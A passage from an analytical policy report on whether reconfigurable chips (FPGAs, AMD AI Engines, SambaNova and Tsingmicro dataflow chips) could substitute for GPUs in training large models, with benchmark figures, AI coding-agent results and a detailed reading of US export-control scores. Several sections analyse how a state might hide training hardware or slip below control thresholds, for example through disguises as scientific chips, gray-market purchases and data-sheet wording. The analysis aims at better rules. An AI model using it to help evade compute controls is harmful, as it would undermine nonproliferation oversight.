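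Training software also has to save checkpoints, copies of the training state that let a run resume after a failure. In inference, a failed card can reload the finished weights. The earlier example with 100 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model used 4,000 cards. If each card fails once every five years on average, one of them will fail about every 11 hours, and a run of several months would almost certainly never finish without checkpoints. The software has to collect the weights and running averages from every card at the same point in training, and restore them correctly when a replacement card joins.

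Developers also change their models often. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers run far more training trials than they release finished models, too many to tune the software for each one. If a circuit is built around one model's matrix sizes and layer types, every change could require another build of several hours and another attempt at timing closure. A state could avoid some of this work by copying the design of a published model, or by running small experiments on ordinary GPUs before moving to the FPGAs.

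### A processor that stays on the chip

Engineers can avoid most of these builds by designing a processor (called an overlay or soft processor), loading it onto the FPGA once, and then writing software for it. Microsoft's Brainwave used this approach for inference.

*Soft GPGPUs for Embedded FPGAs* (Andryc, Thomas and Tessier, 2016) describes a small GPU-like processor built out of an FPGA's logic. The processor ran integer programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, without any change to the circuit. On five test programs, it was on average 44 times as fast as MicroBlaze, a simple soft processor that executes one instruction at a time.

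Overlays can greatly reduce compile time. In *A Scalable, Low-Overhead Finite-State Machine Overlay for Rapid FPGA Application Development* (2017), small control circuits took an average of 553 seconds to build the ordinary way and about a second or less on a preloaded overlay. A compiler for a training processor would have much more to do, but it would still avoid place and route.

The main drawback of a soft GPU is its speed. *Soft GPGPU versus IP cores* (2024) compares one with a fixed-function circuit for Fourier transforms on the same kind of FPGA and finds that the fixed circuit has an advantage of about three times. If training slowed down by the same factor, a state would need three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

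The loss would probably be smaller for large matrix multiplications, because a single instruction can start thousands of multiplications, so handling instructions is a small part of the total work. Boutros and colleagues tested a processor of this type on the Stratix 10 NX, and on one network it kept its multiplying blocks 80% busy.

An overlay seems the most practical choice for a state that wants to train several models. Its engineers would still have to design the processor, including circuits that Brainwave did not need, such as those for multiplying two matrices. They would also need a compiler and the rest of the training software. But they could then make most changes to the model in software.

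### Training GPT-2 on a laptop processor

AMD's AI Engines are processors built permanently into the chip, so they don't need an overlay. AMD also puts them in its Ryzen AI laptop chips, where they form a neural processing unit (NPU) without the programmable logic of an FPGA. Rösti and Franz (2025), in *Unlocking the AMD Neural Processing Unit for ML Training on the Client*, used one of these NPUs to fine-tune the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new text, and each step uses the same forward pass, backward pass and update as training from scratch.

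Rösti and Franz programmed the NPU with low-level tools that gave them direct control over its cores and the movement of data. They ran only the matrix multiplications on the NPU and left the rest to the laptop's ordinary processor (CPU). The multiplications ran 2.8 times as fast as on the CPU. Training as a whole ran 1.7 times as fast on mains power and 1.2 times as fast on battery.

The difference between 2.8 and 1.7 comes from the work that stayed on the CPU. If a share f of the original running time goes on multiplication, and that part becomes 2.8 times as fast, then

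overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/2.8).

A speed-up of 1.7 implies that multiplications took up about 64% of the original training time. Even if the NPU had done them instantly, training would have been only about 2.8 times as fast. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem when they used an FPGA for matrix multiplication and left the rest to a processor.

The NPU also ran far below its peak of about 4 trillion operations per second, sustaining only hundreds of billions. Copying data between the CPU and the NPU took time, and so did reconfiguring the NPU for matrices of different sizes.

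The experiment shows that AI Engines can do the main arithmetic of training, and that two researchers could program them for it. It is much weaker evidence about training on a cluster, because the model fitted on one laptop and Rösti and Franz did not have to divide it between chips or exchange gradients. The programming was also difficult. *IRONSmith* (2026), which describes a visual design tool for the same NPUs, explains that without such a tool programmers need deep expertise, because they must set up the buffers between cores and the order of data transfers by hand.

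### Can AI agents do the work?

AI coding agents already do much of this kind of work for chips that run software. At Meta, agents help convert code written for Nvidia GPUs to run on AMD GPUs. They compile the code, read the error messages and fix it until it builds, and they can write replacements for missing libraries. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta now trains production models on tens of thousands of the AMD chips.

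Hammond and colleagues went further and had agents write operations for Meta's own accelerator from little more than PyTorch's documentation. The agents attempted 568 operations and produced 481 that passed all their tests, which numbered over 20,000 in total. One pass through all 568 took a few hours. The agents ran on open-weight models, which a state could download and run on its own computers. But Hammond and colleagues aimed for correct code rather than fast code, and the accelerator already had a working compiler. On an FPGA, agents would first have to help build a processor for such a compiler to target.

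Agents have also become fairly good at writing circuits. Wang and colleagues gave five models 78 small design tasks and ran the resulting circuits on a real U200 card. The FPGAgent system gives the models design advice, tests their code and returns the errors for them to fix. The table shows how many tasks produced a circuit that gave correct results on the card.

| Model | Ten attempts without FPGAgent | With FPGAgent |
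|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 85% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 55% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 31% | 67% |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now. The last two models in the table have open weights, so a state could use them even if American companies refused to serve it.

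Getting a fast circuit is harder than getting a correct one. Ge and colleagues found that general coding agents are much less effective at HLS than at ordinary software. On 12 small routines, Codex made the circuits 13 times as fast as the unoptimised originals, Claude Code 15 times, and ScaleHLS, a compiler that uses no AI, 18 times. HLSClaw, an agent with tools and instructions made for HLS, made them 31 times as fast. These speeds are estimates from before place and route, and some circuits might run more slowly on a real chip.

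Agents do better when design tools handle more of the detail. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro design circuits for an Alveo U55C card, both in HLS and directly in a hardware description language. The HLS circuits were on average 2.3 times as fast. All 18 HLS attempts produced a valid circuit, compared with 15 of the 18 direct attempts. In one task, an agent used two pragmas to get hardware that examined 256 items at once. When the same agent wrote the hardware description itself, one part of the circuit examined only 32 items at once and another only 8. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with their own language for grids of cells. All five coding agents they tested produced designs that met the requirements in simulation, using about an eighth as much text as in a standard hardware description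 language.

In one task set by Ding, Zou and colleagues, agents designed circuits to multiply two 512-by-512 matrices of 8-bit integers, a calculation close to the main operation in training. The best HLS circuit took 0.40 milliseconds and the best direct design took 1.31 milliseconds. The multiplication requires 2 × 512³, or about 268 million, operations, so the HLS circuit ran at 0.67 trillion operations per second, about half the speed DarkFPGA sustained over a full training step. The agents had at most five rounds of an hour each, and their circuits could use no more than 60% of the chip's resources. This is a good result for a few hours' work, but no agent in these experiments was asked to build a complete training system, with its backward pass, optimizer and links between chips.

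Agents also have to wait for the design software. In one task, simulating the starting circuit took almost as long as the rules allowed, and neither model improved the circuit. Ding, Zou and colleagues suggest that this left the agents too little room to experiment. Place and route causes the same problem on a larger scale. If a training design needed 200 consecutive four-hour builds, the builds alone would take about a month. That is a serious delay, but a state with a programme lasting a year or more could accept it, especially if agents worked around the clock and tested many alternatives in parallel.

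So agents could greatly reduce the shortage of people who understand both neural networks and circuits, which Tao and colleagues name as a main obstacle. They could also help existing chips get closer to their peak speeds. DarkFPGA reached about 8% of its chip's rated 8-bit peak. If agents raised that to 40%, a state would need a fifth as many chips. But agents can't raise the peak itself, and the Alveo V80's 16-bit peak is a 57th of an H100's.

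### Dependence on the vendor's software

Both human engineers and agents rely on design software from the company that made the chip. The circuits from HLSClaw, FPGAgent, and Ding, Zou and colleagues all went through AMD's tools. For most large FPGAs, outsiders don't have a full description of the configuration file, so they can't easily write a complete replacement for the software. A state that already had the software could probably keep using it on its own computers, at least until the licence expired, but it might not get corrections or support for newer chips.

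Open alternatives to vendor tools exist mainly for small, old chips. *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* (2026) describes software that replaces the vendor's tools for two chip families from the 2000s and runs in a web browser. At two of its three settings, it finishes a build in about a fifth of the time the vendor's software takes. Supporting a modern data-centre FPGA would be a much larger project, because developers would have to work out the format and timing of a chip with millions of lookup tables.

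AI Engines are less of a problem in this respect. Taka programmed AMD's laptop NPU with IRON, an open-source toolset in which programmers use Python to describe how data moves between the cores and C++ to describe what each core computes. They can compile the C++ with AMD's proprietary compiler or the open-source Peano.

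## Reconfigurable dataflow chips built for AI

With AMD's AI Engines, programmers avoid most circuit design because the arithmetic units are already built into the chip. Coarse-grained reconfigurable chips extend this idea to the whole chip, using complete arithmetic units and memory blocks instead of lookup tables.

The SN40L, made by the Californian company SambaNova, has 1,040 compute units and 1,040 memory units, compared with millions of lookup tables on a large FPGA. The compiler still does place and route, but it has only about 2,000 units to arrange. The chip's fixed arithmetic circuits also lose much less speed than circuits built from lookup tables. Podobas and colleagues cite an experiment in which engineers copied Intel's Atom processor onto an FPGA, where it ran at 1/37 of its usual clock speed.

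### How a model becomes a layout

*SambaNova SN40L* (Prabhakar, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), the company's own account of the chip, describes an example with four operations: a matrix multiplication, an element-by-element multiplication, a transpose (which swaps rows and columns) and a second matrix multiplication. A GPU would normally run these as several kernels, each reading its inputs from memory and writing its results back. The SN40L can hold all four operations on the chip at once.

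The compiler divides the compute units among the operations according to how much arithmetic each involves, so that no stage holds up the others, and the two matrix multiplications get most of the units. The compiler then puts memory units between the stages to hold intermediate results, using several side by side where one would be too small or too slow. Place and route gives each stage a physical position and sets the paths through the mesh of switches. The data then flows through in small blocks, as on an assembly line. While the second matrix multiplication works on one block, the earlier stages work on the next.

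The transpose needs no compute units because the memory units store the numbers in diagonal stripes, which lets the chip read either rows or columns at full speed. The backward pass needs transposed matrices in every layer, and on an FPGA the designer has to implement the transpose by hand.

Merging operations reduces memory traffic by keeping intermediate results on the chip. When the four operations run separately, the chip performs 39.5 arithmetic operations per byte read or written. Merging the first three raises this to 102.6, and merging all four raises it to 410.4. An Nvidia A100 needs about 150 per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so only the fully merged version would run at the A100's full speed. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that a GPU cannot merge all four, because the transpose forces its processor cores to exchange data through shared memory.

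A large language model won't fit on the chip all at once, so the compiler cuts it into sections, which the chip loads and runs in turn. Podobas and colleagues explain that FPGAs take so long to reload that engineers had little reason to share one among several tasks this way.

### SambaNova's chips as training hardware

The SN40L is much closer to an H100 than to the fastest ordinary FPGA card:

| | AMD Alveo V80 | SambaNova SN40L | Nvidia H100 |
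|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits | 17.5 TFLOPS | 638 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
| On-chip memory | 84 MB | 520 MB | 50 MB (main cache) |
| HBM | 32 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 820 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Ordinary memory attached to the chip | 32 GB | 1,500 GB | none |

If both the SN40L and the H100 sustained 40% of their peak, training the 70-billion-parameter example in 100 days would take about 2,900 SN40Ls, compared with 1,840 H100s.

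Memory capacity would be even less of a problem than on an FPGA. The 1.12 terabytes of training state for that model would fit in the ordinary memory attached to a single SN40L. This memory is slow, at 200 gigabytes per second, but Adam updates would still take up little of the training time. If eight chips shared the model, each update would take just over a second, compared with about 14 minutes for the arithmetic on a batch of 4 million tokens.

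The designers also included features mainly useful for training. The compute units support FP32 as well as BF16, and can do stochastic rounding. Chips can stream data directly to each other, which they need to do when adding up gradients.

It is less clear how much of its peak the chip sustains in training. Prabhakar and colleagues timed training on eight chips with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 13-billion-parameter GPT in which 87.5% of the weights were zero. Merging operations made training and prompt processing roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast as running each operation separately on the same chips, but that comparison doesn't show what share of the peak they reached. The designers also report that eight SN40Ls were 3.7 times as fast as eight H100s, but this was for inference with 150 small models, where the GPUs spent much of their time loading a different model for each request.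 The GPU times were estimates based on published figures.

SambaNova has used its chips for real training runs as well as benchmarks. In 2023 it released BLOOMChat, a chatbot with 176 billion parameters that it had fine-tuned on its own hardware. Most of the computation behind that model had happened elsewhere, because a research consortium had trained the underlying model, BLOOM, on Nvidia GPUs in France. A smaller SambaNova model from the same year, SN-13B-8k-Instruct, is better evidence. The company trained it from scratch on its own chips, with 13 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that took

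6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) = 2.3 × 10^22 operations.

This is more than twice the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring a training run, though about a fortieth of its threshold for prohibiting one. It also far exceeds anything in the published work on FPGA training, where the models had at most a few tens of millions of parameters.

There is less independent evidence. Researchers at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory ran training benchmarks on the SN40L's predecessor in 2023, including one with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. So outsiders have trained only small language models on these chips. Argonne's later study of the SN40L itself, *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024), covers only inference.

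### The turn to inference

SambaNova has since largely left the training market. In April 2025 it laid off about 15% of its staff and shifted its focus to inference. In July 2026 investors valued the company at $11 billion, and *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) described it as an inference business. *SambaNova scales dataflow for AI inference* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company's next chip, the SN50, is aimed at generating tokens for AI agents and long texts.

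SambaNova's customers can now buy the SN50 to use alongside GPUs. *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026) describes a system in which Intel GPUs process the prompt and SN50s generate the answer. The press release *SambaNova SN50 Chips to Power Supermicro's New Inference Racks* (2026) announces a similar product that combines the chips with Nvidia GPUs. Processing a prompt, which SambaNova leaves to the GPUs in Intel's system, is the part of inference most like training, because the chip handles many tokens at once in large matrix multiplications.

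Measurements on the SN40L suggest a technical reason for the change. The chip can start each section of a model without waiting for instructions from the server's processor. This made text generation 1.4 to 8 times as fast, but training at most 1.1 times as fast, because each section runs for much longer in training, so the wait between sections matters less. Prabhakar and colleagues also found that the chip used over 85% of its HBM bandwidth when generating text, whereas H100s rarely exceed 50%. Large-batch training depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and the H100 has the higher peak. Patel and Singh cite a report that 16 SN40Ls can serve a 70-billion-parameter model that would take hundreds of chips from Groq, another maker of inference hardware. The commercial case for the design therefore depends on inference, even though the chip can also train models.

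### Tsingmicro and other Chinese designs

China has a strong reason to develop such chips, since US controls restrict its access to the best GPUs. Its leading maker of reconfigurable chips is Tsingmicro, founded in 2018 by researchers from Tsinghua University. The company has reportedly shipped more than 30 million chips, according to KrASIA's *Tsing Micro nears becoming China's first listed reconfigurable chip company*. That total is a poor measure of training capacity, because Tsingmicro also makes small, low-power chips for cameras and other devices. The product relevant to training is its data-centre chip, the TX81. KrASIA reports that more than a dozen Chinese computing centres each have at least 1,000 Tsingmicro cards.

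Clusters of that size could matter if the chips train well. To complete 10^24 operations in 100 days, the draft treaty's limit for a single run, each of 1,000 cards would have to sustain

10^24 / (1,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) = 116 TFLOPS.

Tsingmicro has advertised 512 TFLOPS at 16 bits for a TX81 module, so the cards would need to reach about 23% of their rated speed. This seems plausible for a chip with a good compiler, but the rating is the company's own. KrASIA does not give the process node, and knowing it would help show whether Chinese factories can make the chip without foreign help.

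Tsingmicro is also working on larger clusters. *专用芯片破解Token高成本难题* (Ji and He, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, describes the "4K supernode" that the company exhibited in July 2026. The name presumably means about 4,000 chips. Optical fibres connect the chips and servers directly, without network switches. Ji and He report that this cuts the cost of the connecting hardware by 90%; such hardware makes up about 40% of the total cost of a conventional data centre. Training would benefit from cheap links, but the company's chief financial officer spoke to the newspaper only about inference.

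Software for training on Tsingmicro's chips exists. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) leads the development of FlagOS, an open-source platform that lets developers run models on many makes of Chinese chip. It includes a library of common operations and another for exchanging data between chips, both of which FPGA engineers would have to build themselves. BAAI lists Tsingmicro's hardware as compatible with vLLM, a popular inference program, and with Megatron, Nvidia's software for training large models on many chips. Compatibility is much weaker evidence than a finished model, and no large language model trained from scratch on Tsingmicro chips is publicly known. Tsingmicro's best-documented result is again in inference. KrASIA reports that it was one of ten Chinese chip companies that had DeepSeek's V4 model running on their hardware on the day of its release.

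Some Chinese engineers hope that new chip designs can make up for older factories. According to TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM Could Match* (2025), Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has argued that 14-nanometre logic with fast memory and a "software-defined" design could approach Nvidia's 4-nanometre training chips. Tom's Hardware called the proposed chip hypothetical and found no evidence that it existed.

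A Shanghai company, Dongfang Suanxin, has since unveiled a 14-nanometre AI chip, the DF1000. TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) gives the company's figures of 520 TFLOPS in BF16 and 6.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, without HBM. If they are accurate, the chip has just over half the arithmetic throughput of an H100 and almost twice its memory bandwidth. The chip may not be reconfigurable, so its speed does not necessarily support the case for reconfigurable designs. But it suggests that a state could make a useful training chip without the most advanced factories.

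### Can they hide?

These chips are far better than FPGAs at training, but they make poor hidden substitutes because manufacturers design and sell them as AI accelerators. US export controls already cover the SN40L, which scores 638 × 16 = 10,208, more than twice the 4,800 at which controls apply regardless of the market a chip was made for. The draft treaty would cover it too, because its definition of AI chips includes "other accelerators".

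Tsingmicro's chips are not well concealed either, and an inspector looking for China's AI hardware could start with the company's own announcements. The company has set up a research centre for reconfigurable computing with support from Beijing's city government. The centre's stated aims include new AI products for computing centres, according to Ecns.cn's *The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Computing Conference Held in Beijing* (2025).

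Scientific computing might be a more promising disguise. Laboratories use supercomputers to simulate weather, materials and nuclear weapons, and a state could order reconfigurable chips for that purpose and then train models on them. The Israeli company NextSilicon makes such a chip for supercomputers. Its Maverick-2 dataflow chip has 96 GB of HBM, more than an H100 has. Sandia National Laboratories in the US has installed it in a test supercomputer.

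Disguising an AI accelerator as a scientific chip works only if the chip is also fast at training, and scientific performance is poor evidence of that. NextSilicon's 2025 benchmarks covered scientific and graph calculations, which depend heavily on memory access. Many simulations also need 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have 53 significant binary digits, compared with eight in BF16. Since a multiplier's area grows with the square of its width, a 64-bit multiplier takes up roughly (53/8)² = 44 times as much space as a BF16 one. A chip that uses its area for wide multipliers therefore has much less room for the narrow ones that make an accelerator fast.

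A manufacturer could include both kinds, as Nvidia does in the H100. But then the chip's 16-bit speed would count toward its export score, and the chip would fit the draft treaty's clause on hardware that "can be effectively repurposed". The disguise might still fool an inspector who relied on product names or sales brochures, but it would be less likely to fool one who measured the chip's speed on a matrix multiplication. Supercomputer chips also have few buyers, so an order for several thousand would attract attention.

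### Is "reconfigurable" a useful legal category?

A treaty could try to close the gap by controlling all reconfigurable chips, but the category has no clear boundaries. Some of the early designs that Podobas and colleagues describe were hardly different from FPGAs. Garp, for example, used lookup tables and let the user configure the chip two bits at a time. Raw, another early design, gave every cell its own instruction memory, which made it very similar to an ordinary many-core processor. A definition broad enough to include both would probably include many common processors too, while a narrower one would encourage manufacturers to design around it.

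Reconfigurability is also a poor guide to how dangerous a chip is. A rule covering all reconfigurable chips would include FPGAs in phone masts and millions of Tsingmicro's small device chips, but exclude GPUs, which are better at training than any of them. A rule based on arithmetic speed, memory and the links between chips would cover the SN40L but not a camera chip.

Still, that speed is easier to calculate for coarse-grained chips than for fine-grained ones. An inspector can work out an SN40L's peak from its clock speed and its fixed number of multipliers. An FPGA's peak also depends on how many extra multipliers the owner builds from lookup tables, and these might double the 8-bit rate of AMD's Versal HBM chips. A treaty that rated chips by their arithmetic speed would therefore need a separate counting rule for FPGAs, but it could treat coarse-grained chips like any other accelerator.

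## How US export rules classify FPGAs

The United States already uses a chip's arithmetic speed to decide whether exporting it requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes a list of controlled goods with two entries that matter for large FPGAs. Entry 3A001.a.7 covers programmable logic and depends on how many signals a chip can exchange with the outside world. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips and depends on how much arithmetic a chip can do. An FPGA can fall under one entry, both or neither.

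Any licence requirement makes it harder for a state to buy FPGAs for training models, and leaves a record of the buyer. But when BIS limits the computing power that data centres can offer Chinese companies, it counts only hardware under the AI entry and a few related ones. An FPGA controlled under any other entry can therefore be hard to import without counting towards that limit.

### Pins and serial links

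Entry 3A001.a.7 covers "field-programmable logic devices", a category that includes FPGAs and some simpler chips. It applies if a device meets either of these conditions:

- It has more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, which are connections that each carry a signal on one wire.
- Its serial transceivers can together send 500 gigabits per second or more in one direction.

Neither condition concerns multiplication or memory, so the entry is a poor measure of AI performance. It still covers most large FPGAs, because they are built with fast links for telecoms and networking customers. The Stratix 10 GX 2800, for example, has up to 96 transceivers with a top speed of 28.3 gigabits per second. Eighteen of them at full speed would carry 509 gigabits per second, enough to meet the serial-link condition. Intel lists the chip under 3A001.a.7.b, the part of the entry for serial links,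 and Agilex 7 parts have the same classification. The chip on AMD's Alveo V80 card would meet the condition with nine of its 60 fastest transceivers.

Small FPGAs usually meet neither condition. For example, a user in the Altera forum thread *IC FPGA* reported that a small Cyclone IV chip had 324 inputs and outputs and no gigabit transceivers. Exporters can send chips like this to most civilian buyers in China without a licence.

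BIS controls the larger FPGAs for national-security reasons, and exporters need a licence to send them to China. Until 29 June 2020, exporters could often ship them without a licence under an exception called CIV, which applied if both the customer and the intended use were civilian. BIS abolished the exception from that date, so suppliers now need a licence even to sell to a civilian network company.

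BIS generally approves exports under this entry if the buyer and the use are civilian, and refuses them if they would help China's military. A maker of phone-network equipment has a plausible reason to buy a few thousand FPGAs, and BIS can't easily tell from an application whether the chips will end up in a training cluster. The licence requirement is therefore more useful for tracking large purchases than for preventing them.

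### How the AI entry scores a chip

The AI entry removes any doubt about whether FPGAs are the right kind of chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the entry, which names field-programmable logic devices and "adaptive processors" alongside GPUs and TPUs. "Adaptive" is the word AMD uses for its Versal chips. What matters is the chip's score, called total processing performance (TPP):

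TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, so 2 × MacTOPS is the TOPS or TFLOPS figure on a data sheet. The bit length is the width of the numbers the chip multiplies, or the width of the wider number if they differ. For example, 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their TPPs. If it supports several number formats, BIS uses the format with the highest TPP.

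The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, a three-dimensional design that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s. The table shows the combinations the entry covers.

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
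| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density thresholds make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the rules by selling several small, fast chips instead of one big one. FPGAs are less likely to reach these thresholds because their programmable wiring and configuration memory take up area but do no arithmetic.

The entry also exempts any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its manufacturer neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Most FPGAs for telecoms, test equipment and cars qualify. The exemption depends on what the manufacturer intended, so the chips keep their classification even if a buyer installs thousands of them in a data centre.

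BIS introduced these thresholds in October 2023. Its January and April 2026 rules on AI chips did not change them, and its summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no change to them.

### The scores of large FPGAs

The next table applies the formula to the peak rates of the FPGAs and hybrids compared earlier. It leaves out multipliers that an owner might build from lookup tables.

| Chip | Peak rate × bit length | TPP |
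|---|---|---|
| AMD Alveo V80 | 74.9 × 8 | 599 |
| Altera Agilex 7 M-Series | 88.6 × 8 | 709 |
| Altera Stratix 10 NX | 143 × 8 | 1,144 |
| AMD Versal VC1902 | (133 + 13.6) × 8 | 1,173 |
| AMD Versal 2VE3858 | 184 × 8 | 1,472 |
| AMD Versal VC2802 | 202 × 8 | 1,616 |
| AMD Versal VP2802 | 256 × 8 | 2,048 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 |

For the VC1902, the calculation adds the AI Engines' 133 TOPS to the DSP blocks' 13.6.

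None of these FPGAs or hybrids comes close to a score of 4,800, and only the last two reach 1,600. AMD sells the V80 as a data-centre card, so the exemption doesn't apply to it, but its score is too low for the entry to cover it. The 2VE3858 is for cars, robots and medical devices, so it would probably stay exempt even if its score rose above 1,600.

A chip's score can change with the number format. When the V80's DSP blocks multiply 27-bit numbers by 24-bit ones, they run at a third of their 8-bit rate, or about 25 TOPS. But each operation counts as 27 bits, which raises the card's score from 599 to 674. Training has no use for 27-bit integers, so the higher score is a poor measure of the chip's value for AI.

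The Stratix 10 NX's score is more uncertain, because the name of Intel's "Block FP16" format is misleading. The right score seems to be 143 × 8, or 1,144, because BIS defines bit length by the inputs to the multiplication, which in this format are 8-bit integers. Taking the name literally would give 143 × 16, or 2,288, which would put the chip in 3A090.b if its logic dies covered between about 390 and 715 square millimetres and Intel had marketed it for data centres.

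The VC2802 scores 1,616, only 1% above the lowest threshold, so a slightly slower clock would take it below. But its AI Engines can also multiply 8-bit numbers by 4-bit ones at twice the 8-bit rate. BIS counts the bit length of the wider number, so this format would double the score to about 3,230. A chip with that score needs a density of only 1.6 to fall under 3A090.b, and the VC2802 would reach that density with any logic area up to about 2,000 square millimetres. Chip factories normally print single dies no larger than about 860 square millimetres. If AMD marketed the chip for data centres, it would therefore almost certainly be covered, and with a logic area of less than about 545 square millimetres it would fall under the stricter 3A090.a.

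The VP2802 scores higher than the VC2802 at 8 bits, but it joins several dies and has a lot of programmable logic. At a TPP of 2,048, its performance density would reach 3.2 only if its logic area were 640 square millimetres or less, and the area is probably larger than that.

### AMD's disclosures

AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2024), its report to investors for the first quarter of that year, confirms that the AI entry covers some FPGAs. AMD wrote that it needed a licence to ship certain Versal FPGAs to China, and that for certain Versal FPGAs it had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping. BIS could then prohibit the shipment or ask for a licence application. Both requirements also applied to customers elsewhere outside the US whose parent company was headquartered in China.

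AMD did not name the parts, but the entry's terms narrow the possibilities. Notification can replace a licence for data-centre chips under 3A090.b and for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are not for data centres. No Versal chip seems to come near 4,800, so the FPGAs that need notification are probably data-centre parts under 3A090.b. Those that need a full licence are probably in 3A090.a, with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The VC2802 could well need a full licence if BIS counts its 8-by-4-bit rate and the chip's logic area is small enough. The VP2802 is more likely to need only notification, if the entry covers it at all.

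In its report for the quarter ending 27 June 2026, AMD repeated that certain Versal FPGAs need a licence for export to China, again without naming them. AMD no longer mentions notification in that paragraph. This could mean that the notification requirement no longer affects any Versal part, or only that AMD shortened its description.

The same report describes a practical weakness in any licence-based rule. AMD sells through several levels of distributors worldwide, and some of its products reach an unofficial "gray market". The company says products bought there are more likely to reach prohibited users, and that it may not be able to eliminate this risk despite audits and customer checks. This is a bigger problem for FPGAs than for the largest AI accelerators, because many small manufacturers have ordinary reasons to buy FPGAs from a distributor.

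### Chances of getting a licence

For most of the period since 2022, Chinese buyers of chips under the AI entry could expect BIS to refuse a license. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that for some chips from January 2026. BIS now reviews license applications case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter ships it from the United States to a user in China or Macau. Nvidia's H200 (an H100 with more memory), AMD's MI325X, and every FPGA in the table are within these limits.

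The conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the US. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an American laboratory must test samples before export. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to ship from other countries.

This policy weakens the case for training on FPGAs. An H200 performs 57 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a V80, so a Chinese company that can get a licence for H200s has little reason to train on FPGAs. But companies can't depend on these licences. AMD received some for its MI325 accelerators in February 2026, and when it reported its second-quarter results it still didn't know whether China would allow the imports. A state that wanted to train in secret would also be unlikely to buy chips under licence, because the purchase requires an application, a laboratory test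 and a list of remote users.

### A maximum that depends on the owner

The AI entry uses a chip's highest theoretical rate, which is assumed to be the highest rate its manufacturer claims. The two rates should match for a GPU, but they can differ greatly for an FPGA because its owner can build more multipliers from the chip's lookup tables.

AMD's 2022 data sheet for its Versal HBM chips claims a total of 157 TOPS for the largest chip, of which lookup tables presumably provide 82. That total gives a score of 157 × 8 = 1,256, about twice the score from the DSP blocks alone. If BIS relies on published claims, AMD could roughly halve the score by deleting one line from the data sheet.

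Basing the score on what is theoretically possible causes a different problem. Because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number's width, N, the same lookup tables can hold about four times as many multipliers if the width is halved. The score gives each operation a weight of N, so the total score from lookup tables follows

score ∝ (1/N²) × N = 1/N.

Each halving of the width doubles the score. Starting from 82 TOPS at 8 bits, the lookup tables alone would give these results:

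| Width of numbers | TOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 82 | 657 |
| 4 bits | 328 | 1,314 |
| 2 bits | 1,314 | 2,627 |
| 1 bit | 5,254 | 5,254 |

These are rough upper limits, because the circuits that add up the products don't shrink as quickly as the multipliers. Even so, a literal reading of "theoretically possible" could give an ordinary data-centre FPGA a score above 4,800 for 1-bit arithmetic, which nobody uses to train large language models. The same chip would score 560 in FP32, which is used for training.

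Whether the VP2802 falls under 3A090.b could depend on whether AMD advertises the multipliers its customers might build from lookup tables. The chip scores 2,048 from its DSP blocks and AI Engines. Another 44 TOPS at 8 bits would bring it to 2,400, and the lookup tables in the Versal HBM chips apparently provide about twice that. Above 2,400, the density threshold drops to 1.6, which the VP2802 would reach with any logic area up to 1,500 square millimetres.

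Testing wouldn't settle the question either. The laboratories that check chips before export to China have to confirm the TPP in the exporter's application. A laboratory can run a standard matrix multiplication on a GPU and compare the result with the data sheet. On an FPGA, a low result might only mean that the laboratory designed a poor circuit for the test.

A rule written for FPGAs could avoid most of these problems by fixing the number format. For example, regulators could count every hard-wired multiplier at 8 bits and add a standard allowance for every thousand lookup tables. The allowance would be somewhat arbitrary, but a manufacturer couldn't lower it by changing its marketing material. An inspector could calculate the score from a list of the chip's parts.

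### Factories and their Chinese customers

The AI entry also affects companies that design their own FPGAs and pay a contract chip factory, or foundry, to make them. The foundry receives a layout and may not know what the finished chip can do. Chinese companies had used intermediaries to get AI chips made at foreign foundries, so in January 2025 BIS issued a rule that puts the burden of proof on the foundry.

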